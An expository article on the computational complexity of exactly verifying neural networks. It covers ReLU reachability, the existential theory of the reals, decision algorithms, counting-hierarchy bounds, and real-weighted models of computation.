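# The existential theory of the reals and the complexity of exact neural network verification

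## What does it mean to verify a neural network exactly?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove that a neural network behaves acceptably on every input from some set, usually an infinite one. Unlike testing, a proof covers the inputs nobody tried, which matters most where a rare failure could do serious harm, as in aircraft collision avoidance or self-driving cars. Verification is exact when the procedure always finishes and correctly reports either that the desired property holds or that it fails, along with an input that violates it. Exact verification takes computing time, and how much it must take is a question for complexity theory, the study of the time and memory that problems require.

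Verification deals with narrow properties of a network. For example, a slight change in an image's brightness should not change its label from dog to zebra, and a robot's controller should not steer right when there is an obstacle on the right. A proof that a network recognises cats is impossible because, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out, nobody can define mathematically which images show a cat.

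### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network is a function built from layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by constants, its weights, and adds another constant, its bias. It then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. If the matrix A holds a layer's weights, the vector b its biases, and f is the activation function, the layer computes

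f(Ax + b).

Each layer passes its result to the next, with no loops, and the last layer outputs N(x). The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) follow the usual convention in theoretical work that weights and biases are rational numbers, while inputs may be any real numbers.

The most common activation function in this literature is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, with ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It outputs zero for negative sums and returns other sums unchanged. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth alternative that maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1. Some neurons use the identity function, which leaves the sum as it is.

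It can be hard to tell what even a tiny network computes. Bollig gives one with three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two numbers, since ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). Bollig also gives a network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It maps (3, 2) to 3.049, (4, 9) to 9.026 and (4, 93) to 92.79, so it seems to compute roughly the maximum. But these three samples cannot establish whether its output stays within 0.3 of the maximum for all inputs between 0 and 100.

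To settle it one needs a specification, a precise statement of which inputs are allowed and which outputs are acceptable. In Sälzer and Lange (2022), *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, as in most of the theory, a specification is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Albarghouthi's example from collision avoidance has this form. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, then the network's score for "do nothing" must be below 1500. (The system takes the action with the lowest score.)

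Write In(x) for the conditions on the input and Out(y) for a region of outputs. The reachability question is whether some allowed input leads into that region:

∃x ∈ ℝⁿ: In(x) and Out(N(x)).

The safety question is whether every allowed input gives an acceptable output:

∀x ∈ ℝⁿ: if In(x), then Good(N(x)).

A network is safe exactly when no allowed input reaches an output that is not good. If Good consists of several inequalities, an output is bad when it violates any one of them, so a verifier can pose a separate reachability question for each. Negating an inequality turns "at most" into "strictly more than", which matters below. The annual competition for verification tools also uses specifications that describe counterexamples, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A tool proves a property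 by showing that no counterexample exists.

Robustness to small input changes fits the same mould. Take an image c that the network assigns to class k, and let N_j(x) be the score the network gives to class j. Robustness within a distance ε means

∀x: if |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then N_k(x) > N_j(x) for every other class j.

Each condition |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε is a pair of linear inequalities, so a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit gives 1,568 inequalities on the input. A counterexample is any image within those limits on which one of the nine other digits scores at least as high as k. The property covers only this image and its neighbours, and it doesn't establish that k was the right label. Albarghouthi and others think that writing the specification is harder than verifying it.

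### A worked example

Consider a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

The hidden neurons are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 1). For a given input, each neuron is either on or off, and the activation pattern records which are on. (If a neuron's input sum is exactly zero, its output is the same whether we treat it as on or off; Sälzer and Lange count it as on.) Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU is either zero or the identity, so the network becomes a linear function.

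| a | b | Inputs with this pattern | N(x) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 ≤ x < 1 | x | stays below 1 |
| on | on | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x | 1, at x = 1 |
| off | off | x < 0, not allowed | – | – |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the claim "N(x) ≤ 1 for every allowed x" is true. Its negation gives the reachability question "is there an x between 0 and 2 with N(x) > 1?", and the table shows that the answer is no. The stricter claim "N(x) < 1" is false because N(1) = ReLU(1) − 2·ReLU(0) = 1. The only counterexample is x = 1.

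The same method works for any ReLU network. Each pattern gives a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve efficiently. But the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Two neurons have four patterns, of which only two mattered here, while 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

### Proofs, tests and "unknown"

Testing can disprove a claim about a network by finding a violation, but it cannot prove that the claim holds for untested inputs. For example, testing the claim "N(x) < 1" at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and so on gives a largest output of 0.9 and misses the violation at x = 1. A million inputs drawn at random from the real interval would almost surely miss it too.

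Other methods are conservative, so they can fail to prove a true claim. Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest, runs the network on a range of values instead of a single number. With x between 0 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so a − 2b lies between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove N(x) ≤ 1, because the calculation ignores that a and b depend on the same x. Cutting the input range into smaller pieces does not help. On the piece from 1 to 1 + δ, the upper bound is 1 + δ, which is above 1 however small δ is. The method can go on forever without proving a claim about two neurons that splitting by activation pattern proved in two lines.

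A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives nearly the same definitions. Interval arithmetic is sound because its bounds always enclose the true values, but incomplete because those bounds may be too wide to certify a true property. The verifier then ends in what *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network outputs, calls a "don't know" state. An exact verifier is sound and complete, always stops, and allows no numerical tolerance in its answer.

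Real tools fall short of this in more than one way. In the 2026 competition, a tool could report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. A correct verdict earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150, so reporting "unknown" was better than guessing. An exact algorithm also doesn't guarantee an exact program. *No Soundness in the Real World* warns that the solvers behind such tools may use heuristics that break soundness. Verifiers built for ordinary software did worse. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran several of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, with 900 seconds for each, and found that most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong.

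The example also shows how allowing a tolerance can make a true claim appear false. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a small error. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1 would pass as a counterexample to the true claim N(x) ≤ 1. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct, a problem that Ladner and colleagues describe. Under the 2026 rules, only a counterexample that meets the specification with no tolerance can overturn another tool's proof.

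### What "hard" means

Complexity theory studies families of questions. One such family is "Given a ReLU network and a specification, is the region reachable?", and each network with its specification is an instance. The size of an instance is the number of symbols needed to write it down.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares NP problems to Sudoku, where filling in the grid is slow but checking a full one takes seconds. For the question whether N reaches an output of at least 1, the number x = 1 is a certificate. co-NP contains the problems whose no answers have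 such certificates. Safety questions resemble these problems, since one bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It includes both NP and co-NP, because a computer can try the possible certificates one after another and reuse the same memory each time.

A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, in polynomial time. Bollig gives a reduction from networks whose hidden layers mix ReLU and identity neurons to networks whose hidden layers use only ReLU. Since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), two ReLU neurons can replace each hidden identity neuron, with the next layer doing the subtraction. The number of neurons at most doubles and the function stays the same. Any fast method for the ReLU-only networks would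 therefore handle the mixed ones too.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. An NP-complete problem is therefore as hard as anything in NP. Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete and the safety question is co-NP-complete. With only identity neurons, reachability is in P. How hard the NP-complete problems are depends on whether P and NP differ. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe they do, but no proof was public at the end of November 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that week that he felt one was not far off (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

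Proving that a problem is NP-hard does not prove that solving it takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says roughly that 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case, but this is a conjecture. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had produced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that OpenAI also published a version for the proof checker Lean, and that refuting the hypothesis would not make P equal to NP.

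Hardness concerns the worst case over a family, so unless the class collapses, no method is fast on all instances. Many instances can still be easy. The two-neuron network above took a few lines of algebra, and whole subfamilies can be easy too. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability is in P when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, and according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), the same holds for ReLU networks of any depth that are only one neuron wide. A hardness result therefore does not show that any particular trained network is difficult to verify.

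Still, verification can be hard even without perfectly chosen weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a result by Soltanalian in which small random noise disturbs every weight and bias of a ReLU network before verification starts. No sound and complete verifier then runs in polynomial time on average over the noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

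### Is ∃R the right class?

The reachability question is whether there is a real x that meets certain conditions. ∃R is the class of problems that reduce to a question of the same form, whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger, and at first sight it seems the natural complexity class for exact verification.

It is more than the network N requires, because the graph of N consists of straight pieces and its counterexample is the number 1. But if a neuron squares its input, the only inputs that give an output of exactly 2 are √2 and −√2. Their digits never end, so writing down the input no longer gives a short certificate in the obvious way. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports, from earlier work by Wurm, that exact verification is ∃R-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation and ∃R-hard for several others.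 It concludes that exact verification lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and co-NP. That is too strong as a general statement, because ReLU networks are an exception and the conclusion for the other activations depends on the unproved belief that ∃R is not inside that hierarchy. Does ∃R describe the difficulty of exact verification in general, or only that of certain networks and certain questions about them?

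## What is the existential theory of the reals, and how hard is it?

The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the set of true sentences of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that φ holds", where φ combines polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether such a sentence is true means deciding whether φ has a real solution. Changing a single number can change the answer:

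x + y = 3 and x·y = 1 has a solution,

x + y = 1 and x·y = 1 has none.

In both systems, (x − y)² must equal (x + y)² − 4xy. In the first, this is 9 − 4 = 5, so x = (3 + √5)/2 and y = (3 − √5)/2 is a solution. In the second, it is 1 − 4 = −3, so there is no real solution, because the square of a real number can't be negative.

The class ∃R, read "exists R", contains every problem that reduces to ETR in polynomial time. The class ∀R contains the complements of these problems. A typical ∀R question is whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables, so safety questions with polynomial constraints belong to ∀R.

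To turn a reachability question into such a system, we give each neuron's output a variable and write down the equation it satisfies. A neuron that squares its sum z gives y = z². ReLU also fits because y = ReLU(z) means that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Reachability for ReLU networks is therefore also in ∃R, but it is only NP-complete.

∃R stays the same under small changes to its definition. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) note in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that the constants may be integer, rational or even algebraic. Equations can also replace inequalities. The equation (y − x)·z² = 1 has a solution z exactly when x < y, and x + z² = y has one exactly when x ≤ y. Several equations of the form p = 0 can then be combined into one by setting the sum of the squares of their left-hand sides to zero. Schaefer and Štefankovič (2022) explain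 in *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* that such steps reduce any system to the question of whether a single polynomial of degree at most 4 has a real zero.

They had also shown that existential sentences with only strict inequalities are as hard to decide as existential sentences in general. So the complexity doesn't depend on whether a specification uses "at most" or "less than", although the answer for a particular network can. (The tent-shaped network above satisfied N(x) ≤ 1 but not N(x) < 1.) The kinds of relation allowed matter more for universal sentences. If φ contains only equations and no "not", a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether φ holds for all real numbers, because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is rarely zero at a random point.

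### Solutions too long to write down

Showing that ETR is in NP would require a short certificate for every solvable system. The obvious certificate is a solution, which a computer could check by substituting the numbers. This works for linear inequalities with rational coefficients, because any solvable system of them has a solution made of reasonably short fractions, but it fails once variables can be multiplied together.

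The equation x² = 2, which came up with the squaring neuron, has no solution in fractions. This alone is not fatal, because "the positive root of x² − 2" is a short and exact description. But a system can force numbers that satisfy only polynomials of enormous degree. If all variables are positive, the chain

x₁² = 2, x₂² = x₁, …, xₙ² = xₙ₋₁

makes xₙ the 2ⁿ-th root of 2, and no polynomial with integer coefficients and degree below 2ⁿ has that root. Here the right polynomial, X^(2ⁿ) − 2, happens to be easy to write down. In general it can have exponentially many terms.

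Squaring in the other direction produces numbers that are too long even though they are whole. Take

x₀ = 2, x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁², …, xₙ = xₙ₋₁².

The only solution has xₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), a number with 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits. For n = 10 it has 309 decimal digits and is too large for the double-precision numbers that most programs use. For n = 30 it has about 323 million decimal digits, though the system has only 31 short equations. Strict inequalities can also force values this large, since x₀ > 2 and xᵢ > xᵢ₋₁² imply xₙ > 2^(2ⁿ). Adding the equation y·xₙ = 1 then makes y positive but too close to zero to be distinguished from it in ordinary computer arithmetic.

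A certificate could instead give a recipe, such as "start with 2 and square it 30 times". But then the checker has to compare numbers given only by recipes, and nobody knows how to do that quickly. The problem PosSLP isolates this difficulty. Its input is a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that starts from the number 1, and the question is whether the last result is positive. PosSLP involves no search, yet nobody has shown that it is in NP. The same is true of deciding whether a sum of square roots such as √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at least k. Schaefer and colleagues explain that this is why the travelling salesperson problem with cities in the plane is not known to be in NP, since checking a proposed tour means comparing its length, which is a sum of square roots, with a bound.

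These examples rule out using the solution itself as a short certificate, but not every other kind of certificate. Schaefer and colleagues write that NP = ∃R remains possible, though most researchers consider it unlikely. One reason for doubt is a result by Sontag, which Schaefer and Štefankovič cite. If sentences about real numbers may use addition but not multiplication, the existential ones give exactly NP, and those that alternate "there exists" and "for all" give the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. NP = ∃R would therefore imply that multiplication can always be eliminated.

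### ETR-INV and other complete problems

A proof that a new problem is ∃R-hard usually starts from a version of ETR with very few kinds of constraint. One common choice is ETR-INV. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, uses it in this form: every variable lies between 1/2 and 2, and every constraint is x = 1, x + y = z or x·y = 1. (The first kind is only a convenience, because x·x = 1 also forces x = 1 in this range.)

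It may seem odd that reciprocals can replace multiplication. The trick is that

1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x).

To get x², one can subtract 1/(x + 1) from 1/x, take the reciprocal of the result, and then subtract x. For x = 4/5, the two reciprocals are 5/4 and 5/9, their difference is 25/36, the reciprocal of that is 36/25, and subtracting 4/5 leaves 16/25, which is (4/5)². All these numbers lie between 1/2 and 2. For other values of x, the full reduction has to shift and rescale the numbers to keep them in this range. Products follow from squares because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y².

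A reduction from ETR-INV needs only gadgets that hold a value, add, and take a reciprocal. It never has to represent a huge number or a logical "or". Restricting the variables to a small range doesn't make the problem easier, because the long strings of digits then come after the decimal point. A range-restricted form of ETR-INV gives each variable its own interval inside [1/2, 2], which helps when a gadget works only for a narrow range of values.

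The art gallery problem, a well-known ∃R-complete problem, is to decide whether k guards can see every point of a gallery whose floor plan is a polygon with n corners. Chvátal proved in 1975 that n/3 guards, rounded down, are always enough, but some galleries need fewer. Researchers soon knew that finding the smallest number is NP-hard, but they couldn't show that the problem is in NP because the guards may have to stand at points with complicated coordinates. Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow eventually proved that it is ∃R-complete.

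Another ∃R-complete problem is deciding whether a given graph can be drawn with straight edges and at most k crossings. Requiring straight edges makes the problem hard, since with curved edges it is in NP. It can also increase the number of crossings needed. Schaefer and colleagues show a graph with eight vertices that needs eight crossings with straight edges but only six with curved ones. Training a neural network is also ∃R-complete.

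∃R can also be defined using BSS machines, idealised computers that store real numbers exactly. It consists of the problems that these machines can solve in polynomial time when they may guess real numbers, take only strings of bits as input, and have 0 and 1 as their only built-in constants.

### Algorithms that always give an answer

Algorithms can decide ETR. This is not obvious, because no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1948, Alfred Tarski published a method that decides every sentence about polynomials over the reals, including those that mix "for all" and "there exists". The method is called quantifier elimination because it replaces a formula with an equivalent one that contains neither phrase.

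Both systems at the start of this section have the form x + y = s and x·y = 1. Substituting y = s − x gives x² − sx + 1 = 0, which has a real root exactly when s² ≥ 4. This condition does not involve x or y, and it holds for s = 3 but not for s = 1. Tarski's method eliminates variables like this for arbitrary polynomials, but its running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

In 1975 George Collins introduced cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which cuts space into finitely many cells where no polynomial in the system changes sign and then tests one point in each cell. Take the system

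x² + y² = 1 and x + y > 1.5.

The algorithm first finds the values of x where the arrangement of the circle and the line changes. The circle begins at x = −1 and ends at x = 1. It never crosses the line x + y = 1.5, because substituting y = 1.5 − x into the circle's equation gives 2x² − 3x + 1.25 = 0, which has no real root (its discriminant is 9 − 10 = −1). The algorithm therefore needs to check only the two endpoints and one point between them. At x = −1 and x = 1, y is 0, so x + y is −1 or 1. At x = 0, y is 1 or −1, so x + y is again 1 or −1. None of these sums reaches 1.5, so no cell contains a solution and the system has none.

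With more variables, the algorithm repeats the elimination step for each one. Each round compares polynomials in pairs, which can roughly square both their number and their degree, so the exponents double each time. Later methods compute at least one sample point in every connected piece of the solution set, typically by looking for the lowest points of a suitable function, so they don't have to map the whole space. For m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, the running times grow as follows, ignoring factors that depend on the length of the coefficients.

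| Method | Year | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski | 1948 | beyond any fixed tower of exponentials |
| Collins | 1975 | (md)^(2^O(n)) |
| Grigoriev and Vorobjov | 1988 | (md)^O(n²) |
| Renegar | 1992 | (md)^O(n) |

O(n) stands for at most a constant times n. If the constants were 1, then with md = 10 and ten variables, Renegar's bound would be 10¹⁰ and Collins's would be 10¹⁰²⁴. But the constants are not 1. In 1991 Hoon Hong estimated that, for a system of two quadratic polynomials in two variables, Collins's method would need less than a second and the singly exponential methods more than a million years.

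All these methods take at least exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that this is necessary. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied it, because 3SAT with n variables translates directly into an ETR sentence with n variables, but the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's new 3SAT algorithm as roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. For any fixed c > 0, this is less than 2^(cn) once n is large enough, but still far from polynomial.

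### Between NP and PSPACE

The translation from logical formulas also shows that ∃R contains NP. Schaefer and colleagues use the formula "(p or not q or r) and (not p or not r)", which becomes

(p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1) and (p = 0 or r = 0).

The variables may take any real value, but a value such as 0.5 satisfies none of these equations. The system has a real solution exactly when some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies the original formula.

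John Canny proved in 1988 that ∃R lies in PSPACE. His algorithm uses "roadmaps", networks of curves that run through every connected piece of the solution set. It can take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory. Schaefer and Štefankovič note that polynomial memory is also enough to decide sentences that alternate between "there exists" and "for all", as long as the number of alternations is fixed.

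In 2024 Schaefer and colleagues wrote that these two bounds were all that anyone knew about where ∃R stands among the traditional classes. In June 2026, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* still listed as open whether ∃R lies in the counting hierarchy, which would be a better upper bound.

### The counting hierarchy

The counting hierarchy (CH) starts from the class PP. An NP problem is to decide whether at least one candidate passes a quick check, while a PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the candidates do, such as whether a logical formula is true for most ways of setting its variables. The first level of the hierarchy, C₁P, is PP itself. At each further level, the check may also call a subroutine that solves problems from the level below in a single step. CH is the union of all the levels. It contains the whole polynomial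 hierarchy and lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers expect it to be smaller than PSPACE.

Counting helps with numbers that are too long to write down. In a number with 2ⁿ binary digits, the position of any one digit takes only about n bits to write. *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) explains that a single majority vote can combine exponentially many bits if a computer can find each one quickly. A fixed number of nested votes can then carry out arithmetic on exponentially long numbers. The paper used this method to show that the complex version of ETR, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in complex numbers, is in CH.

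The version for real numbers followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists it under the title "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". According to Meiburg, the result proves that CH contains the problem of deciding sentences about real numbers with any fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all". It places ∃R in the 26th level of CH.

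Meiburg had completed a similar proof with ChatGPT a week earlier, on 29 September. ChatGPT wrote essentially all of it, and Meiburg reports that researchers who are working through the argument find its most essential parts correct. This proof puts ∃R much lower:

∃R ⊆ BPP^(C₃P) ⊆ C₄P.

The middle class contains the problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with a subroutine for the third level. The proof gives level 9w + 17 for sentences with w alternating blocks of quantifiers.

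Meiburg's basic argument, before the refinement to level four, begins much like the sampling algorithms above. Adding the squares of the equations gives a polynomial F that is never negative and is zero exactly at the solutions. If there are no solutions, F stays above a positive threshold. This threshold can be as small as the numbers that repeated squaring produces, but a short sequence of arithmetic operations computes it. The proof then adds a tiny multiple of each xᵢ⁶ to F. At the new function's minimum, its first derivatives are all zero, which gives equations of the form xᵢ⁵ = gᵢ(x), where gᵢ has degree at most 3. Such a system has exactly 5ⁿ complex solutions, counting repeated ones. The original system is solvable exactly when F is below the threshold at one or more of these points that are real.

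The remaining task is to determine whether such a point exists without listing every point. The proof assigns each point a test value, negative for the real points that qualify and positive for the other real points, and multiplies all the values together. Points that are not real come in mirror-image pairs, whose values a + bi and a − bi multiply to a² + b², so they can't make the product negative. The product is therefore negative exactly when the number of qualifying points is odd. Because an even number of qualifying points would go undetected, the algorithm guesses a short list of extra conditions that singles out one of them. The product has exponentially many factors and far too many digits to write down, but the algorithm can compute its sign using nested majority votes.

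This result makes it unlikely that ∃R is as hard as PSPACE. If an ∃R problem were PSPACE-complete, PSPACE would lie in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. The same holds for ∀R, because each level is closed under complement. Exact verification of networks with non-linear polynomial activations is therefore probably easier than the hardest problems in PSPACE. But the result does not show that verification is tractable, because the first level of the counting hierarchy already contains NP and the second contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. It also leaves open whether ∃R lies inside the polynomial hierarchy.

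The complex version of the problem is much closer to NP. *Some algebraic and geometric computations in CH via Chow forms* (Andrews, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) describes a result by Koiran that puts it in AM, a variant of NP in which the checker may use random numbers. Koiran's proof assumes an unproved statement about prime ideals. According to the paper, Cureton and Thorner, building on OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, claim to have proved a version of that statement, which would make Koiran's result unconditional. Under plausible further assumptions, AM equals NP and the complex problem is NP-complete. Over the reals, an algorithm must also tell which solutions are real and which satisfy the inequalities, and no similar bound is known. The paper's new theorems move further problems about complex solutions from PSPACE into CH but do not improve the bound for ∃R.

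Proving that ∃R is larger than NP would be a breakthrough, and it would also prove that P ≠ PP. This is because if P were equal to PP, the counting hierarchy would collapse to P, and NP and ∃R would be the same class. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to separate NP from ∃R, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle even the P versus NP question soon.

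## Does it matter whether the weights are real numbers or fractions?

The networks so far had fractions as weights, although their inputs could be any real numbers. Because the weights are fractions, the network and its specification can be written as a finite string of symbols, which is the form of input that NP and ∃R are defined for. But mathematicians often let the weights be real numbers too, and √2 and π can't be written with finitely many digits. Studying how hard it is to verify such a network requires a model of a computer that can take real numbers as input.

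### A computer that stores real numbers

The usual model is the BSS machine, which Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale introduced in 1989. Each of its registers holds one real number with full precision. In one step the machine can add, subtract, multiply or divide two of these numbers, or test whether a number is at least zero and choose its next instruction accordingly. The program is a finite list of instructions. In Meer and Wurm's definition (*Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ*, 2025), it may also contain a fixed, finite set of real constants, which always includes 0 and 1.

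Every operation counts as one step, however many digits the numbers have. The size of an instance is how many real numbers it contains, so 5 and π both have size 1. Squaring 2 thirty times, as in the previous section, takes thirty steps. The machine runs a ReLU neuron with multiplications, additions and one test.

A BSS machine that starts from 0 and 1 can never compute √2, because adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing fractions only gives fractions. But it can check whether a proposed value y is √2 by testing whether y·y = 2 and y ≥ 0. The model has its own versions of P and NP, based on computing and checking respectively. P_ℝ contains the problems that a BSS machine can decide in a number of steps polynomial in the instance size. NP_ℝ contains the problems whose yes answers have a witness, a list of real numbers, that such a machine can check in polynomially many steps.

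Blum, Shub and Smale proved that it is NP_ℝ-complete to decide whether a system of polynomial equations with real coefficients has a real solution. The problem is in NP_ℝ because a solution serves as a witness. It is NP_ℝ-hard because polynomials can describe every run of a program that checks witnesses. The description has a separate variable for the content of each register after each step. A multiplication becomes an equation z = x·y, and a test becomes "either x ≥ 0 and the program continues here, or x < 0 and it continues there".

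Two restrictions turn NP_ℝ into ∃R. The instances must be strings of bits, and the program may not contain any constants except 0 and 1. (Other fractions would do no harm, since the machine can build any particular fraction from 1 in a fixed number of steps.) Bürgisser and Cucker, in *Counting complexity classes for numeric computations II*, call the first restriction taking the Boolean part of a class and mark the second with a superscript 0. In this notation,

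∃R = BP(NP_ℝ⁰),

where BP stands for "Boolean part". The witness may still consist of arbitrary real numbers, and this is the only advantage that matters here over NP apart from exact arithmetic.

Exact arithmetic alone seems to add less. Suppose the machine gets whole numbers as input and no witness. Schaefer and colleagues describe a result that an ordinary computer can match it in polynomial time if it can call a subroutine for PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. The ordinary computer stores the operations instead of their results and calls the subroutine whenever the program compares two numbers. Meiburg shows that a fast randomised algorithm can solve PosSLP with a subroutine for PP. The corresponding bound for ∃R needs a subroutine two levels higher in the counting hierarchy.

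### Checking a counterexample

BSS machines are awkward for writing actual algorithms because they have no separate integers to use as addresses. Even adding up a list of numbers usually requires an index that points to the next entry. Erickson, van der Hoog and Miltzow (2019), in *Smoothing the gap between NP and ∃ℝ*, therefore use a real RAM, which has one array of registers for real numbers and another for integers of limited length. They prove that a problem is in ∃ℝ exactly when a real RAM can check its yes answers in polynomial time, given the instance as integers and a witness that may contain real numbers.

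This makes it easy to show that reachability is in ∃R for many networks, because the witness can be the counterexample itself. Consider the robustness question for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, ten outputs, and 784·100 + 100·10 = 79,400 weights. The algorithm checks the 1,568 inequalities on the pixels, runs the network with 79,400 multiplications and about as many additions, and compares the scores. The same argument works for deep networks of squaring neurons, where the numbers may become far too long to write down, because the real RAM does each arithmetic operation in one step regardless of the numbers' length.

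Erickson and colleagues also asked how often a witness needs enormous precision. For a wide class of ∃R-complete problems, they found that small random changes to the input almost always remove the need, so only contrived cases still require it. Their theorem requires the polynomials computed during the check to have limited degree. A squaring neuron doubles the degree, so 30 layers can raise it to 2³⁰, about a billion. Running such a network is still a valid way to check a counterexample, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the precision the counterexample needs.

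The real RAM has no instruction for rounding a real number to an integer, because with one it could manipulate huge integers in single steps and solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Adding a one-step test for whether a number is an integer would be even worse. Meer and Wurm point out that one could then guess real numbers, test that they are all integers, and check whether they solve a given polynomial equation, although no ordinary algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists. The real RAM also lacks the exponential function, so this argument does not cover the sigmoid.

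### Three meanings of "real weights"

Is verifying real-weighted networks ∃R-complete? It depends on where the weights enter the problem.

The weights may be fractions given as part of the instance, so that only the inputs range over all real numbers. The results by Wurm and by Sälzer and Lange are for this setting. Reachability is then ∃R-complete for networks with non-linear polynomial activations. For ReLU networks it is NP-complete even though the inputs are real numbers, so it is not ∃R-complete unless NP = ∃R.

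If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the claim does not make sense as it stands, because an instance is then a list of real numbers and ∃R contains only problems about strings of bits. The class to compare with is NP_ℝ. Reachability belongs to NP_ℝ for every activation function that a BSS machine can compute in polynomially many steps, again because the machine can run the network on a guessed input. Reachability may or may not also be NP_ℝ-complete, and the answer may differ between squaring neurons and ReLU.

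Finally, the problem may ask for the weights themselves. Consider a network with a single hidden neuron, N(x) = v·ReLU(w·x), and ask whether some positive v and w give an output of 6 for the input 1. The condition is v·w = 6. Fixed weights would only multiply the neuron's value by a known number, but here two unknowns are multiplied together, so the problem is no longer linear even with ReLU. Such products make training ∃R-complete. That result does not carry over directly to ordinary verification, where the weights are already known. Verification with weights that may vary within given ranges differs from both, because the property must hold for all weights in those ranges.

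### ReLU networks with real weights

For ReLU, fixed real weights turn out to behave much like fractions. Take a variant of the tent-shaped network,

N(x) = ReLU(w·x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

where w is a real number between 0 and 2, and ask whether the output can be at least t. Suppose someone proposes the activation pattern in which both neurons are on. Then x lies between 1 and 2, and the output is w·x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − (2 − w)·x. It is at least t exactly when

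x ≤ (2 − t)/(2 − w).

Such an x exists if the fraction on the right is at least 1. Checking this takes two subtractions, one division and one comparison for any w, including irrational ones. For w = t = √2, the fraction is exactly 1, so x = 1 is the only input with this pattern that reaches the bound.

The general method is the same. The witness uses one bit per neuron to record which neurons are on, and the machine then solves the linear program that remains. With many inputs and neurons, a simple division can't solve this program, so a BSS machine needs a method whose number of steps depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities.

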